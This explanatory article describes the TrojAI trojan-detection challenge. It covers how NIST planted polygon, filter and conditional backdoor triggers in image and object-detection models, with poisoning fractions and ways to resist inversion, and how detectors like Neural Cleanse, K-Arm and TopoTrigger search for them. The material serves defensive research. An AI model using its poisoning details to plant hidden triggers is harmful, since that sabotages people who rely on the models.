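# Polygon Triggers in the TrojAI Trojan-Detection Challenge

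## The TrojAI challenge and its first polygon triggers

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a US research programme on telling sabotaged AI models from clean ones. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder within the intelligence community, paid for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the test models and scored the entries. In the first round, the models classified traffic signs, and the sabotage took effect when a small single-coloured polygon appeared on the sign.

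A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour trained into a model that makes it give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker under a particular condition. The trigger is the change to the input that creates that condition. The usual example is a sticker on a stop sign. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba et al., 2020) describes a model that learns to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few extra pictures to the training data, showing stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs, but anyone can make it misread one by attaching a yellow sticky note, and a car that relied on the model could drive straight through. The stop sign is the source class (what the picture really shows), and the speed limit sign is the target class (what the trojan makes the model report).

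A good trigger rarely appears in normal use. If yellow squares turned up on stop signs every day, the owner would notice the errors. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) add in *The TrojAI Software Framework* that the attacker should be able to produce the trigger at will. An IARPA fact sheet (2024) notes that the trigger can also be something that already exists in the world, as long as it is present only when the attacker wants the effect. In either case, the owner can learn almost nothing about whether a trojan is there from accuracy on ordinary test images.

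Trojans resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model after training and can exist even if nobody has tampered with the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, that the two can look alike from outside, because a patch that reliably flips a model's answer might be a planted trigger or a weakness that somebody found. They differ in how the weakness arose, which the defender in TrojAI is not shown.

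### The buyer's problem

TrojAI assumed that a model's user had not trained it. A company or agency that buys or downloads a classifier must decide whether to trust it without having watched the training or seen the data. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models. Its early scope mostly excluded another defence, searching training sets for poisoned images.

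*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) sets out what a defender may assume. Sikka, Sur and colleagues wrote it at SRI International, one of the research teams under contract to the programme. The defender has the model's architecture, all its learned weights and a small set of clean images with known labels, but does not know the trigger, the source classes, the target class or the training method. Round 1 broadly followed this arrangement, and each model came with example images from every class it could recognise, none of them from its training set. Access to the weights gives the defender much more to work with than a customer who can only send images to somebody else's server.

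IARPA announced the programme at a meeting for prospective bidders in February 2019, published the formal call that May, and started work in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and the harder task of removing a trojan once found. The programme started with image classification partly because researchers on adversarial examples already used it heavily. Another reason was that one can compute how an image classifier's output would respond to a small change in any input pixel, and so use optimisation to search for effective changes. This is less direct with text, which comes in discrete tokens.

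### What a detector had to do

Each team wrote a detector, a program that took in one model at a time and returned a probability that the model was trojaned. Teams packed their detectors into software containers and sent them to NIST, which ran them on its own machines with the network disconnected. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to the teams instead, but rejected this because people could then have solved hard cases by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automatic tools.

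Round 1 had 1,200 models. The 1,000 in the training set were public, and each came with the correct answer so that teams could develop their methods. The public leaderboard scores came from a test set of another 100 models. The last 100 were the holdout set.

The holdout set guards against overfitting to the test models, which can happen even though teams never see them. If a team submits twenty versions of a detector and keeps the one that scores best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck on those 100 models. So when Round 1 closed in August 2020, NIST took every container that had met the pass mark and ran it on the holdout models too (NIST, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, 2020).

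That pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. Cross-entropy scores a predicted probability against the truth, and lower is better. If a detector returns the probability *p* for a model, its penalty is

−ln(*p*) when the model is trojaned, and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean,

and the score is the average penalty over all the models. Always answering 0.5 gives ln 2, about 0.693, so NIST was asking for half the penalty of a detector that knows nothing. Putting a probability of 0.71 on the right answer every single time would just about do it. Confident mistakes are expensive. An answer of 0.9 costs 0.105 if the model is indeed trojaned and 2.303 if it is clean.

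NIST also reported ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. Because only the order of the probabilities matters, a detector that assigned 0.51 to every trojaned model and 0.49 to every clean one would have a perfect ROC-AUC, but its cross-entropy would be 0.673, far outside the pass mark. Later leaderboards could put ROC-AUC first.

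### From a traffic sign to a trojaned model

Karra and colleagues use four terms to describe how the programme's open-source software assembles a poisoned picture. An *entity* is all or part of an image; the examples in TrojAI's *Getting Started* guide are the outline of a traffic sign and a post-it note. A *transform* alters an entity, for instance by rotating or blurring it. A *merge* combines two entities into one, and a *pipeline* sets the order of these operations. A poisoned picture in Round 1 has three entities: a sign, a polygon and a road scene.

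NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page, which documents Round 1, describes fictional road signs. Each model learned to recognise five of the 600 possible designs.

The polygon has between 3 and 12 sides and one uniform colour, which NIST chose by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the three colour channels. Each model's polygon keeps the same colour in every image. The example images are stored in red, green, blue order, but the models expect blue first, so if a detector doesn't convert the images, a red polygon is fed to the model as a blue one. The polygon sits on the surface of the sign, at a location the defender does not know. It covers about 6% or about 20% of the sign's area, with a random variation of four percentage points either way.

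It is unclear how the generator places the polygon's corners. NIST's Round 1 page gives the number of sides but no rule for where the corners fall. The TrojAI package's reference documentation doesn't give one either, since its ready-made image triggers are rectangles and a reversed Greek lambda. The rule should be in a separate public repository of round-generation code, which *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2022) cites. The rule matters because corners spaced around a rough circle produce compact blobs, while corners scattered freely can produce long spikes, and a detector that expects one shape might do badly on the other. Teams also couldn't simply look at the shapes in Round 1, because each model's folder holds the model file, the example images and the correct answer, but no picture of the trigger. NIST's *image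 classification aug2020* page, for Round 2, adds such a picture for each model with a polygon.

NIST then applied a projection to the sign to imitate the view from an angle, and placed it on a road background. The package's standard pipeline uses the same order. It merges the trigger with its immediate background, transforms the result, and merges that with the wider scene. If NIST's own code followed this order, the polygon slants with the sign, as a real sticker would. Bajcsy and colleagues, several of whom built the datasets at NIST, say the backgrounds for Rounds 1 to 4 came from existing video of roads and cities, including the Cityscapes and KITTI 360 collections.

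A picture of a sign with a coloured polygon on it becomes poisoned only when it is given the wrong training label. The software keeps a table with one row per image and separate columns for the true label and the training label. The two labels match unless the image is poisoned, in which case the training label is the target class. To fit this table, a model has to learn to output the target class instead of the true one when the polygon is present.

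Last, NIST trained the model on the mixture of clean and poisoned images, using one of three standard image-recognition architectures (ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121). Reese and colleagues report that in the early rounds each model was trained from scratch, starting from different random weights. Two models could therefore behave similarly but have very different weights, so a detector could not just compare a suspect model with a clean one to see which weights had changed.

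A trojan has to work on images with the trigger without making the model less accurate on clean ones. Karra and colleagues check this on three groups of test images: all the clean ones, the ones with the trigger, and clean images from the classes under attack. The third group shows whether the trojan has made the model worse at recognizing clean images of an attacked class, such as stop signs. In Round 1 the models classified more than 99% of images correctly, which NIST called human level. High accuracy also kept the contest fair, because a badly trained model makes errors even without a trojan, and a detector could easily mistake those errors for signs of one.

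### Which classes the trigger attacked

A global trigger makes the model classify images of any class as one target class. Later rounds also had class-conditional triggers, which work only on images from specified source classes, and filter triggers, which recolour the whole image. Round 1 very probably had only global triggers, though NIST's page for the round does not state this outright.

The best evidence comes from Sikka and colleagues, who worked with the models from Rounds 1 to 3. They write that all classes were poisoned in Round 1, and one, two or all classes in Rounds 2 and 3. *DeBUGCN* (2025), a later paper on detection, also describes Round 1 models as having poisoned images from each class. The software also triggers every class by default, although a default is weak evidence of what NIST chose.

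"All classes poisoned" describes the source classes but doesn't specify the target classes. The package can relabel every triggered image as one fixed class, or it can shift each label by a set amount, so that class 1 becomes class 2, class 2 becomes class 3, and so on. Shifting the labels would poison every class but wouldn't be a global trigger in the sense used here. NIST refers to "the target class" in the singular, which suggests a fixed target.

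### How much poison

Besides the polygon's size, NIST varied the trigger fraction, the share of images that are poisoned. This too had two levels, about 10% and about 50%, each with a random variation of five percentage points.

On a sign that covers 10,000 pixels, a 6% trigger covers 600 pixels, roughly a 24-by-24 square, though with random variation the real figure could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000. A 20% trigger covers 2,000. The models take in images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, so if the sign keeps its size in the finished picture, the smaller trigger is little more than 1% of the input. If there are 1,000 training images of this sign and the trigger fraction is 10%, 100 of them carry the polygon and the false label, and the other 900 are clean.

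With a global trigger and five classes of 1,000 images each, the four source classes might each contribute 100 mislabelled images. The model then trains on 1,400 images with the target label, and 400 of them, or 29%, show some other sign with a polygon on it. At a poisoning fraction of 50%, 2,000 of the 3,000 images with the target label are poisoned, or two thirds. A real attacker hoping to escape notice would presumably want to poison far fewer images.

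This arithmetic applies the fraction to each attacked class separately, which is how the software's setting works and how *DeBUGCN* describes the data. NIST defines the fraction as the percentage of images "in the target class" that are poisoned. Taken literally, that could mean the share of poisoned images among all images with the target label. A 10% fraction would then need only about 111 mislabelled images in total, fewer than 30 from each source class. The first reading has better support, but the ambiguity matters when comparing Round 1 with other work on poisoning rates.

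### What NIST controlled and what it left to chance

NIST set up Round 1 as a designed experiment, deliberately varying architecture, polygon size and trigger fraction to learn which factors make a trojan hard to detect. Three architectures and two levels of each of the other factors gave twelve combinations, with about 42 trojaned training models for each if NIST spread them evenly. None of the three factors showed a strong link with detectors' scores in Round 1.

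NIST let the number of sides and the colour vary at random and recorded both for each model. An analyst can still check whether, for example, triangles are easier to find than twelve-sided shapes, but NIST did not balance the data so that each number of sides would appear equally often with each architecture.

NIST also varied a longer list of properties that had nothing to do with the attack. It changed the weather between rain, fog and sun, and the background between town and country. It rotated images by up to 30 degrees, resized and shifted them by up to 10%, mirrored them left to right, added noise, cropped them and moved the sign around within the scene. A well-trained sign classifier has to handle such changes, and a model that recognised signs only in sunshine would have poorly represented one that somebody might buy.

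A trojaned model trained on such varied pictures cannot rely on one exact arrangement of pixels. It has to respond to the polygon when it is tilted, mirrored, smaller or partly hidden by fog. This makes the attack more practical, since a sticker on a real road never looks quite the same twice. The variation may also help the defender. Sikka and colleagues' method assumes that a usable trigger still works after small changes, so a detector might succeed by finding a pattern close to the original trigger.

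### The trojaned models without a trojan

A few Round 1 models labelled as poisoned had no trigger because of a bug in the code that embedded the triggers. NIST advised people not to use these models.

NIST has given two different counts. Its Round 1 page lists six such models, numbers 184, 599, 858 and 1088 in the training set and numbers 77 and 83 in the test set. The official data records list the same models in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the training set and the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the test set. But in a notice to the challenge's mailing list, NIST counted only four, two in training and two in test, and identified them as numbers 184, 599, 858 and 1088. It added that the holdout set was unaffected.

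One guess that fits both versions is that NIST originally numbered the training and test models in one series. A set of 1,000 models numbered from zero has no number 1088, but the training and test sets together have 1,100 models. Two of the four models on the mailing list could then be test models that later appeared on the page a second time under new numbers. Dropping every model on either list is the safe course for anyone using the data.

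Four wrong labels among 500 supposedly trojaned training models will hardly affect a detector, but two in the test set matter more because only about 50 of the 100 test models were meant to be trojaned. If a detector correctly found nothing in those two and returned 0.01 for each, but NIST scored them as trojaned, each would incur a penalty of 4.6. Together they would add 0.092 to the average over 100 models, more than a quarter of the penalty that the pass mark allowed. They would also lower the ROC-AUC of an otherwise perfect ranking by about 0.02.

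## How later rounds changed the triggers

In Round 1, each trojaned model had one trigger, a compact patch of a single colour, which very probably worked on every class of sign. A detector that relied on these regularities could score well and still miss a trojan built differently. NIST removed the regularities a few at a time over the following rounds. Reese and colleagues call this a crawl-walk-run approach, with each round ideally harder than the one before.

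### Round 2: filters and selective attacks

Round 2, in August 2020, added filter triggers, which recolour the whole image, to the existing polygon triggers. NIST used five Instagram-style filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. Each trojaned model had either one of these filters or a polygon as its trigger.

Filters are hard to find by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that would set off a trojan, without knowing the real trigger. Many such searches look for a compact patch that drastically changes the model's answer. Reese and colleagues call this the localization assumption. These searches usually penalise large patches, since otherwise they could change the answer by repainting the entire sign. But a sepia filter alters every pixel, so the penalty steers the search away from it. The size of the change also depends on the original colour,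 so white paint and grey asphalt turn brown by different amounts, and a fixed patch copied from one picture to the next can't reproduce that. To recover a filter, a detector has to search for a recolouring rule.

An attacker also needs access to the camera or the image file to apply a filter such as sepia to a whole scene, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

The number of classes, previously fixed at five, now ranged from 5 to 25, and the trojan attacked one class, two classes or all of them. These changes make the search much longer. With a global trigger in a 25-class model, a detector need only try 25 target classes, using images of any sign. If the trigger works on a single source class, there are 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of source and target. To save time, a detector might test each candidate patch on an even mixture of all 25 classes. But even the exact trigger would then work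 on only 4% of the images, and the detector would probably discard it.

The polygons varied much more in size. NIST drew each one's area from a continuous range of 2% to 25%, instead of Round 1's two levels. NIST describes the percentage as a share of the image area, but that can't be right for every model, because the signs covered 20% to 80% of the background and a polygon covering 25% of the image would not fit on the smallest ones. If the percentage is a share of the sign, as in Round 1, the smallest polygons covered about 200 of the image's 50,176 pixels (the area of a 14-by-14 square) and the largest about 10,000.

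The trigger fraction ranged from 1% to 50%. At 1%, ten poisoned images among 1,000 of an attacked class had to be enough to plant the trojan.

The number of architectures rose from three in Round 1 to more than twenty. NIST's description lists 23, but its list of model names has only 22, omitting VGG19. The increase matters most for a detector that reads the weights directly, since the number and size of the layers differ between architectures. NIST balanced the round around the number of classes, the trigger type and the number of attacked classes. It recorded but did not control polygon size, trigger fraction and architecture, the three factors it had controlled in Round 1.

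### Round 3: models that are harder to fool

Round 3 (December 2020) kept Round 2's triggers and design, but NIST added adversarial training. This method slightly changes some training images in whatever way most increases the model's error, but keeps their labels. The model thus learns to withstand such changes.

The round's documentation, NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, lists two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds up the change over several steps, trimming it to a set limit after each. "Fast is Better than Free" (FBF), named after a 2020 paper by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, uses one larger step from a random starting point, so it needs much less computing time.

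The limit, which sets the strength of the attack, was 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 for each colour value. NIST attacked 10% or 30% of the training batches and ran PGD for 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. It scaled the steps to add up to twice the limit, which is enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. With a limit of 8 and four steps, for example, each step is 4.

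Round 3 used robust models to reduce false alarms, in which a detector mistakes an accidental weakness in a clean model for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say false alarms were a major issue throughout the programme. They explain that robust models widen the difference between accidental weaknesses and planted triggers. If a clean model has few weaknesses, a patch that works is more likely to be a planted trigger. Trigger inversion assumes that a working patch is evidence of a trojan, and that assumption was somewhat safer in Round 3.

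The remedy is indirect, though, because a limit of 16 allows faint changes across the whole image, whereas a polygon changes a small area completely. A model can become robust to the first and remain vulnerable to the second. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that accidental weaknesses continued to cause problems and that the teams had to devise their own checks to filter out false alarms.

NIST also began supplying example images with the trigger applied for each trojaned training model, so teams could now see the effects of filters as well as polygons.

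### Round 4: several triggers, with conditions

In Round 4 (February 2021) a trojaned model could have two triggers, and NIST attached conditions to them.

The simplest trigger makes the model misclassify one source class as one target class, which Reese and colleagues call a one-to-one mapping. A model can have two of these at once, so that one trigger turns class 2 into class 3 and the other turns class 5 into class 1. In a one-to-two mapping, two triggers share a source class, so class 2 becomes class 3 or class 4 depending on which trigger is present. NIST used no more than two targets per source class, although more are possible in principle if the triggers look different enough for the model to distinguish them.

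A second trigger does not necessarily make the trojan harder to detect, because finding either one is enough.

Conditions on when a trigger works are more of an obstacle to detection. Some Round 2 triggers were already class-conditional, meaning they worked only on certain source classes. A spatial-conditional trigger works only in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the sign, and a spectral-conditional trigger works only in a particular colour.

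A model might have two spectral triggers for stop signs. (NIST's signs are fictional, but real ones are easier to follow.) A red polygon on the sign makes the model answer "speed limit", a blue polygon of the same shape makes it answer "yield", and a green one leaves the answer as "stop". If the triggers are also class-conditional, the red polygon does nothing on a no-entry sign. With spatial conditions, both polygons could be red and identical in shape, and whether the model answers "speed limit" or "yield" would depend on where the polygon is on the stop sign. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the documentation for a later round, describes this possibility and extends the spectral condition to filters, where the wrong filter has no effect.

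A model will not reliably learn such conditions from poisoned images alone. If the red polygon appears only on stop signs, always with the label "speed limit", the model can fit the training data with the simpler rule that a red polygon on any sign means "speed limit", which would give it a global trigger. To prevent this, NIST also pasted polygons onto images that did not meet the condition and left their labels correct. A yield sign with a red polygon keeps the label "yield", so the model has to use both the sign and the polygon. A stop sign with a green polygon keeps the label "stop", which teaches the model that the colour matters too.

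These non-working triggers probably also make a trojan harder to find by trial and error. Trigger inversion typically starts from an arbitrary patch and improves it gradually, which works best if a nearly correct patch already has some effect. A model trained on correctly labelled images with orange polygons may not react until the patch is properly red. How closely the patch must match the trigger presumably depends on which wrong colours and places the training images contained.

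NIST had 1,835 spare Round 4 models, more than the 1,583 it released. Some had missed the accuracy requirement and others were extras, so the number of spares doesn't show that conditional trojans are hard to plant.

### Round 11: localised filters and a new architecture

NIST spent most of the next year and a half on text, then returned to image classification with Round 11 in September 2022. Majurski (2022) told participants in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard* that the aim was to capture their progress since Round 4.

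The maximum number of triggers rose to four. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST stopped there because each additional trigger increases the risk of unintended errors. NIST recorded 19 properties of each trigger, up from 11 in Round 4.

The new kind of trigger was a filter that recolours only part of the image. It causes problems for a detector that treats polygons and filters as separate cases. The filter is compact like a polygon, but it has no fixed colour because its appearance depends on the picture underneath. A detector searching for a fixed patch can therefore find the right area but not the right contents. If it searches instead for a recolouring of the whole image, it may find the right colour change but apply it far too widely.

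The models now used three architectures: ResNet50, MobileNet v2 and a vision transformer. ResNet50 and MobileNet are convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small local patterns and combine these into larger ones layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and can relate every tile to every other from the first layer on. Teams had developed their methods on convolutional networks in the earlier image rounds, so adding the transformer tested whether those methods depended on a convolutional structure.

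NIST also controlled the probabilities of rain and fog in Round 11. In Round 4 it had let them vary without balancing the values, and so few models had high values that Reese and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about how the weather affected detection.

### Rounds 10 and 13: triggers for object detection

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object-detection model draws and labels a box around each object it finds, so an attacker has more ways to spoil the output. NIST lists four for Round 13. A trigger can give a box the wrong label, delete it ("evasion"), move it ("localization") or add a new one ("injection"). A moved box shifts up, down, left or right by its own size, so it sits beside the object. An added box surrounds the trigger itself.

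A trigger may affect only the object it sits on or every object of the source class in the picture. Reese and colleagues show a photograph of several zebras in which the model misses only the one with the patch. NIST calls the wider effect "global", but such a trigger still applies to only one source class, unlike a global trigger in a classifier. It can lie in the background, away from the objects it affects.

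The usual way to search for a trojan in a classifier is to go through the classes and look for a patch that produces each one. This can fail when the trigger deletes or moves a box, because a deleted box has no target class and a moved box can keep its correct label. The detector must either search for each effect separately or find a sign that the effects share. In Round 13, it had ten minutes of computing time per model.

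Round 10, in August 2022, used models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Round 13 followed in February 2023. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, explained that the Round 13 models had more spare capacity than those trained on COCO. A model needs less of its capacity to tell a few synthetic signs apart than to recognise many kinds of objects, which may leave more room for a trojan. NIST wanted to know whether the extra capacity made trojans easier to plant and how it affected detection.

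NIST also wanted to know whether detectors could handle different kinds of images. It trained some Round 13 models on synthetic signs placed on street scenes, either real or from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and others on aerial photographs. It used three architectures, SSD, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR, but left out DETR for the aerial photographs because training was unstable.

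The polygons in this round could have a texture, which Reese and colleagues say was meant to make them harder to reconstruct. The colour of a plain polygon of any size takes three numbers to describe. In a textured polygon every pixel can differ, so describing one with 600 pixels may take 1,800 numbers. Detectors could no longer save effort by assuming one uniform colour. A trojan could also require a particular texture or shape, so a red square might activate it while a red triangle might not.

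NIST put non-working triggers into clean models as well. Without them, a detector might have learned to spot any model trained on polygons, whether or not it had a trojan.

In later rounds, NIST planted trojans in models that already had trained weights, instead of training each model from scratch. Reese and colleagues report that this shifted the weights only slightly, which in some ways made detection simpler, especially for methods that analyse the weights.

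NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds on text, cybersecurity, reinforcement learning and large language models as well as images. The table covers the image rounds that tested detection, with model counts from Reese and colleagues. NIST's counts differ slightly for Round 4, which it lists with 1,008 training models, and Round 13, which it lists with 128 training, 192 test and 192 holdout models. NIST also dates the Round 10 data to July 2022.

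| Round | Date | Triggers | Training / test / holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | One polygon of uniform colour | 1,000 / 100 / 100 |
| 2 | August 2020 | A polygon or a whole-image filter; one, two or all classes attacked | 1,104 / 144 / 144 |
| 3 | December 2020 | As in Round 2, in adversarially trained models | 1,008 / 288 / 288 |
| 4 | February 2021 | Up to two polygons or filters, with class, spatial or spectral conditions | 1,007 / 288 / 288 |
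| 10 | August 2022 | Triggers that change an object-detection model's labels or boxes | 144 / 144 / 144 |
| 11 | September 2022 | Up to four polygons, whole-image filters or localised filters | 288 / 216 / 216 |
| 13 | February 2023 | Triggers that mislabel, delete, move or add boxes, including textured polygons | 121 / 185 / 180 |

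## How detectors search for a hidden polygon

A detector in the image rounds received a trained model and a few clean pictures of each class, but no trigger. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's responses. Bolun Wang and colleagues published the basic method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019, and several TrojAI teams built on it.

### The basic search

The detector picks one class, *t*, and supposes that it is the trojan's target. It then looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify pictures of other signs as *t*. Two arrays describe the patch: a mask *M*, which sets where the patch lies and how opaque it is, and a pattern *P*, which holds its colours. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, write the picture with the patch on it as

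*x̂* = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *P*,

where *x* is the clean picture and the dot multiplies the arrays value by value. Pattern values run from 0 to 255 and mask values from 0 to 1. A mask value of 0 leaves the picture alone, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and anything in between mixes the two. If a pixel has brightness 200, the pattern there is 40 and the mask is 0.25, the result is 160. Real stickers are not see-through, but the search needs these intermediate values so that it can change the mask gradually.

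The detector then chooses *M* and *P* to minimise

*L*(*t*, *F*(*x̂*)) + *α*‖*M*‖₁

over all its clean pictures. *F* is the model under test, and *F*(*x̂*) is its prediction for the patched picture. *L* is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class *t*, so it is close to zero when the patch works. ‖*M*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which for an opaque patch is the number of pixels it covers. The constant *α* sets the price of each extra pixel.

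The search starts from an arbitrary patch. The detector pastes it onto the pictures, runs the model, and computes how a small change in each value of *M* and *P* would affect the total. It then adjusts each value slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats these steps many times. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose a model classifies five signs, A to E, and has a trojan that makes it classify any sign bearing a green polygon as E. With *α* set to 0.001, when the detector tests E, a patch that repaints 8,000 pixels and raises the probability of E to 0.99 scores 0.01 + 8.00 = 8.01. A green speck of 100 pixels that raises it only to 0.3 scores 1.20 + 0.10 = 1.30. A green patch of 600 pixels that raises it to 0.99 scores 0.61, so the search should settle near it. When the detector tests C, it has no trojan to exploit, so it must paint something that looks like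 C to the model. Suppose the best such patch repaints 2,400 pixels, for a score of 2.41.

Suppose the five searches produce masks of 2,100, 1,900, 2,400, 2,000 and 600 pixels, the last for E. Neural Cleanse checks whether any mask is exceptionally small. The median size is 2,000 pixels and the median distance from it is 100, so the mask for E is 14 such distances below the median. The detector reports a trojan with target E, and the mask gives it an approximate picture of the trigger.

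It is hard to tell from only five numbers whether one is exceptional. Shen and colleagues instead used a fixed limit, calling a TrojAI model trojaned if its smallest mask summed to less than 300. Many of the real polygons were far bigger. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the polygon triggers in Round 2 had between 85 and 3,200 pixels, which is less than NIST's stated percentages would imply. The search evidently often finds something smaller than the attacker's polygon that works just as well.

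Polygons suit this method. An opaque polygon can be described exactly by a mask that is 1 inside it and 0 outside, and a pattern with the same three colour values throughout. It is also compact, so the penalty on size steers the search towards it. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) adds that a localised trigger makes large changes to a small set of pixels, and that the search should ideally cover as few candidates as possible while still including the real trigger. The uniform colour probably helps too, since even a rough blob of about the right colour may have some effect.

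### Choosing which class to search

Neural Cleanse needs 529 searches to fully cover a 23-class model, 23 for global triggers and 506 for pairs of source and target classes. Shen and colleagues found that it could not finish such a model from Round 2 in 15 hours. NIST's time limit for that round averaged ten minutes per model.

One shortcut is to run every search for ten steps and continue only with the smallest masks, but this often discards the right class. In one Round 2 model with 14 classes, the mask for the true target was still larger than most others after ten steps, so it was discarded. Over the first four rounds, the shortcut classified only 58% of models correctly. Another scanner from 2019, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), raises the activity of individual neurons and looks for any that push many pictures towards the same class. It then inverts a trigger only for the most suspicious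 neurons, so it can also miss the trojan. In one Round 1 model, the neuron that carried the trojan ranked 134th, and ABS followed up only the top ten.

K-Arm, the method that Shen and colleagues proposed, never finally rules a class out in this way. Its name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each "arm" is a search for one target class, or for one pair of classes. K-Arm gives every arm two rounds of optimisation, where a round means finding a smaller patch that still works on at least 99% of the pictures. After that it picks one arm at a time. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the arm with the highest value of

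(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + *β* / current mask size,

with *β* set to 100,000. (The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would reward a lack of progress, but the explanation in the text is clear.) A mask that has shrunk from 4,000 to 3,000 in ten units of time scores 100 for progress and 33 for size. At 300 pixels the size term alone is worth 333. Early on, then, K-Arm favours classes whose masks are shrinking fast, and later it favours classes whose masks are already small.

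The random picks matter because the true target's mask is often not the smallest at first. In a sample of 100 trojaned models per round, it was the smallest in only 60–70% of models after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end.

For the rounds with more classes, Shen and colleagues added a quick screening step. Poisoning leads the model to associate the target class with ordinary features of the attacked signs, so the target tends to score somewhat high even on clean pictures. When searching for a global trigger, K-Arm keeps only the classes that rank in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean pictures. Across Rounds 2 to 4, this cut the average scan from 1,773 seconds to 138 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

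Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. The original timings roughly match this for Rounds 2 to 4, but in Round 1, with only five classes, K-Arm saved about half the time, taking 276 seconds per model against 624 for Neural Cleanse and 543 for ABS. It was also more accurate, with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 on the Round 1 training models against 0.73 for Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive search is less accurate because it also optimizes heavily for classes the trojan doesn't target, and sometimes gets their masks small enough to look like triggers.

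### Better candidates

Even with a penalty on size, an optimiser can scatter its changes in specks across the picture, whereas a polygon is one connected shape. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from Stony Brook University and SRI International, introduces TopoTrigger, which adds a penalty for disconnected pieces.

TopoTrigger's penalty treats the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value. As an imagined flood drains from this landscape, each peak appears as an island, which joins a higher neighbour when the water falls to the saddle between them. The drop in water level between an island's appearance and its merger measures how distinct the island is. TopoTrigger squares this drop for every island except the most distinct one and sums the squares. With one peak at 0.9, another at 0.6 and a saddle at 0.2,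 the lower peak adds (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 to the penalty. The optimiser can reduce the penalty by lowering that peak or raising the saddle, so stray pieces either vanish or join the main patch. The penalty does not restrict the patch's outline, so it suits polygons with an unknown number of sides.

TopoTrigger also searches without guessing the target class, accepting any patch that changes the model's prediction from the correct class to a wrong one. This avoids a separate search for every possible target, but the wrong class may be unrelated to the trojan. To compensate, TopoTrigger runs the search three times and favours patches that differ from those already found. A small neural network, trained on models labelled clean or trojaned, then classifies the model from the patches' size, position, number of pieces and effect on it.

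In cross-validation on the public training models, TopoTrigger reached an ROC-AUC of 0.90 in Round 1 and 0.92 in Round 4. Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the method and repeated the Round 4 test:

| Version | ROC-AUC, Round 4 |
|---|---|
| Full method, three candidates | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| Without the penalty for disconnected pieces | 0.89 ± 0.04 |
| Two candidates | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| One candidate, so no reward for diversity | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
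| Full method, without labelled models | 0.63 |

The drop of 0.03 without the connectedness penalty is well within the margins of error, but it is more believable because Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with six amounts of training data, from 25 to 800 labelled models. The penalty helped each time, by 0.03 to 0.06. Searching for several different candidates helped more, by 0.07 to 0.09.

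The labelled models made by far the largest difference to TopoTrigger, which did little better than guessing without them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of its lead over Neural Cleanse and other methods that don't learn from labelled examples. Their scores for those methods also warrant some caution, because a baseline's score seems to depend a good deal on who runs it and with what settings. They report an ROC-AUC of 0.50 for Neural Cleanse in Round 1, no better than chance, while Shen and colleagues measured 0.73 on models from the same round.

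### Guessing the patch

Gradients require access to the model's weights. Zhang, Chen and Koushanfar (2021), in *TAD*, asked whether a detector could work using only queries. They took known polygon triggers and changed one property at a time. The trojan still worked every time when they moved the polygon, and 80–100% of the time when they changed its shape. Changing the colour or size could result in a success rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, though a random colour had more than a 50% chance of being fairly effective.

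TAD therefore pastes squares of nine sizes onto the centre of each picture in a random colour, instead of trying to reconstruct the polygon. It counts how many sizes make the model give a wrong answer with a score of at least 0.999. If enough of them do, TAD calls the model trojaned, and otherwise it tries another colour. A single colour exposed 54% of trojaned models. If the colours were independent, four would expose 1 − 0.46⁴, or about 96%. But each new colour also increases the chance that TAD will wrongly call a clean model trojaned, and accuracy peaked at four colours.

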